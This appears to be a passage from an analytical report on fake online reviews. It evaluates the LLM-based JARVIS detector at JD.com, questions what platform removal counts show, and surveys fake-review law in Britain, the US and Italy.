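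2. It adds the users, devices, network addresses and products connected to these reviews, along with other reviews from the same sources at around the same time.
3. A language model reads the evidence, gives the review a risk score and writes out its reasoning. The site acts automatically on high-risk reviews and sends medium-risk ones to human inspectors.

JARVIS was compared on 300,000 JD.com reviews with other detectors, including FraudSquad, which had an AUC above 0.999 on its own simulated fakes.

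| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| FraudSquad | 60.1% | 68.6% |
| Method of He and colleagues | 81.5% | 80.3% |
| JD.com's existing system | 83.0% | 95.3% |
| JARVIS | 90.1% | 98.8% |

About one in 83 of JARVIS's flags was wrong, compared with one in 21 for the existing system. JARVIS's accuracy fell more when the researchers removed the users, devices, addresses and products than when they removed the similar reviews. This fits the view that a shared phone or address is harder to disguise than text.

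However, Lu and colleagues don't explain how they decided which of the 300,000 reviews were fake. If the labels came from JD.com's earlier checks, the test has the same weakness as the studies that rely on Yelp's filter. The paper also reports no test against fraudsters who adapt.

In live use, JARVIS cut the time inspectors spent on each check by 75%, and 96.4% of its written analyses were both accurate and persuasive. Inspectors who decide that quickly may rely more on its analysis of the evidence. Lu and colleagues did not measure how often inspectors catch JARVIS's mistakes.

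JD.com adds more than 1.5 million reviews a day to the system's database, so it runs the full check only when review statistics look abnormal or someone asks for one. A campaign that keeps those statistics normal, like the ones EMERAL plans, might never trigger it. Fakes posted more than 30 days apart would also not appear together in a search for similar reviews.

JARVIS should work well against a fraudster who rewrites every review but runs many accounts from a few phones. When recruits use their own phones at home, it has only similar text and shared products as evidence. It also requires the site to keep logs of people's devices and addresses. JARVIS's written reasoning could help a wrongly accused reviewer appeal, but only if the site discloses it.

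### What removal counts leave out

Platforms publish how many reviews they remove. Trustpilot removed 7.8 million in 2025, up from 4.5 million the year before, according to NewsIreland.EU. Software made 91% of the removals, and more than 200 specialists handle complex cases, according to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026). Trustpilot also had 10,338 consumer warnings on business profiles, 20% more than in 2024.

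None of these figures measures recall, the share of all fakes that Trustpilot caught. Assuming every removal was correct, about 870,000 fakes stayed up if Trustpilot caught 90% of the total, and 7.8 million did if it caught half. Removals could have increased because of more fraud, better detection or both. The 91% describes only how Trustpilot found the fakes it removed.

*New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) reports that Google blocked or removed over 292 million Maps reviews in 2025 and published more than a billion. The 292 million covers every kind of policy violation, not only fake reviews. Google also restricted more than 782,000 accounts, or one for about every 370 reviews it blocked or removed. Either those accounts were extremely busy or Google removed many reviews without restricting the accounts behind them. The difference matters because an account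 is usually harder for a fraudster to replace than a review.

When Google sees a spike in spam reviews, it now removes them, pauses new reviews on the business's profile, and tells the owner and the public why. The pause limits the damage from an attack, including scams in which someone posts one-star reviews and demands payment to remove them. But it also stops honest customers from posting, and a slow campaign wouldn't trigger it.

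Amazon emphasises cooperation and belongs to the Coalition for Trusted Reviews, which started in 2023 and includes Tripadvisor, Booking.com, Expedia Group, Glassdoor, Docplanner and Trustpilot. Cooperation could help with sellers who move a product to another site after a removal, if the companies share what they know about those sellers.

The number of reviews removed also doesn't show how long they stayed up. Most fake-review campaigns on Amazon are very short, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Is Amazon’s Fake Review Response 94 Days Too Late?* If Amazon deletes a review three months after it appears, the deletion still counts as a success, although the seller may already have made sales from the review.

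Which? investigated Facebook, Google and Trustpilot undercover and found cases that a simple check could have caught. Two reviewers had posted the same French text, which translates as "This is a fake company and fake reviews. Five stars!!!", within two days of each other. One business still had a Trustpilot score of 4.9 after Trustpilot had put an alert on it for misleading behaviour, and first-time reviewers had left 91% of its five-star ratings. Trustpilot told Which? it had since removed suspected fake reviews from the businesses involved.

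To estimate what a platform misses, an auditor needs fakes that someone identified without the platform's help. Suppose a regulator collected 1,000 reviews that sellers had ordered in recruitment groups, and found that the platform had removed 600. The platform's recall for that kind of fraud would be about 60%. Removal counts would then be more useful, because the regulator could compare them with an estimate of the total number of fakes.

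### What the law adds

Behavioural detectors make fraud more expensive by forcing fraudsters to disguise it, while the law can punish fakes that have already been published. In Britain, rules on fake reviews under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 have applied since April 2025. Any business that publishes customer reviews must take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fakes, Business Quarter reports. The rules also cover reviews that conceal a commercial incentive, so a recruited buyer who hides a refund breaks them even though the purchase was real.

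The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces the Act, can fine companies directly. By October 2026 it had opened 20 consumer investigations under the new regime, according to *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026). Between April and October 2026 it settled seven cases and imposed fines of more than £11.8 million. It also opened six investigations, into Ryanair, Euro Car Parks, Microsoft, Virgin Atlantic, Trainline and Red Driving School, none of which is a review site.

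According to Oak and Shafiq, the US Federal Trade Commission proposed rules in 2023 that would let it prosecute businesses for failing to disclose an incentive in a review. The final rule, from August 2024, bans buying and selling fake reviews, and also bans payment conditional on a review being positive or negative. The ban on conditional payment covers the refund trade on Amazon, where buyers get their money back only if they leave five stars. Courts can fine businesses that knowingly break the rule. The rule doesn't make a site liable merely for hosting a fake review, so it mainly affects sellers and brokers. The British Act also places a duty on sites.

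In March 2026, Italy's competition authority fined the review site Trustpilot €4 million over the authenticity and representativeness of the reviews it publishes. Trustpilot disputes the findings and has said it will appeal.

A penalty deters sellers less when they are unlikely to have to pay it. A seller who faces a £100,000 fine but has only a one in 1,000 chance of being caught has an expected loss of £100, which may be less than the price of the fake reviews. Suspicious ratings and shared reviewers can help a regulator decide where to look, but they don't prove that anyone paid for reviews. Proof is more likely to come from recruitment posts, private messages and refund records. Refunding real customers is the disguise that best defeats behavioural detectors, but it also creates a record of payments.
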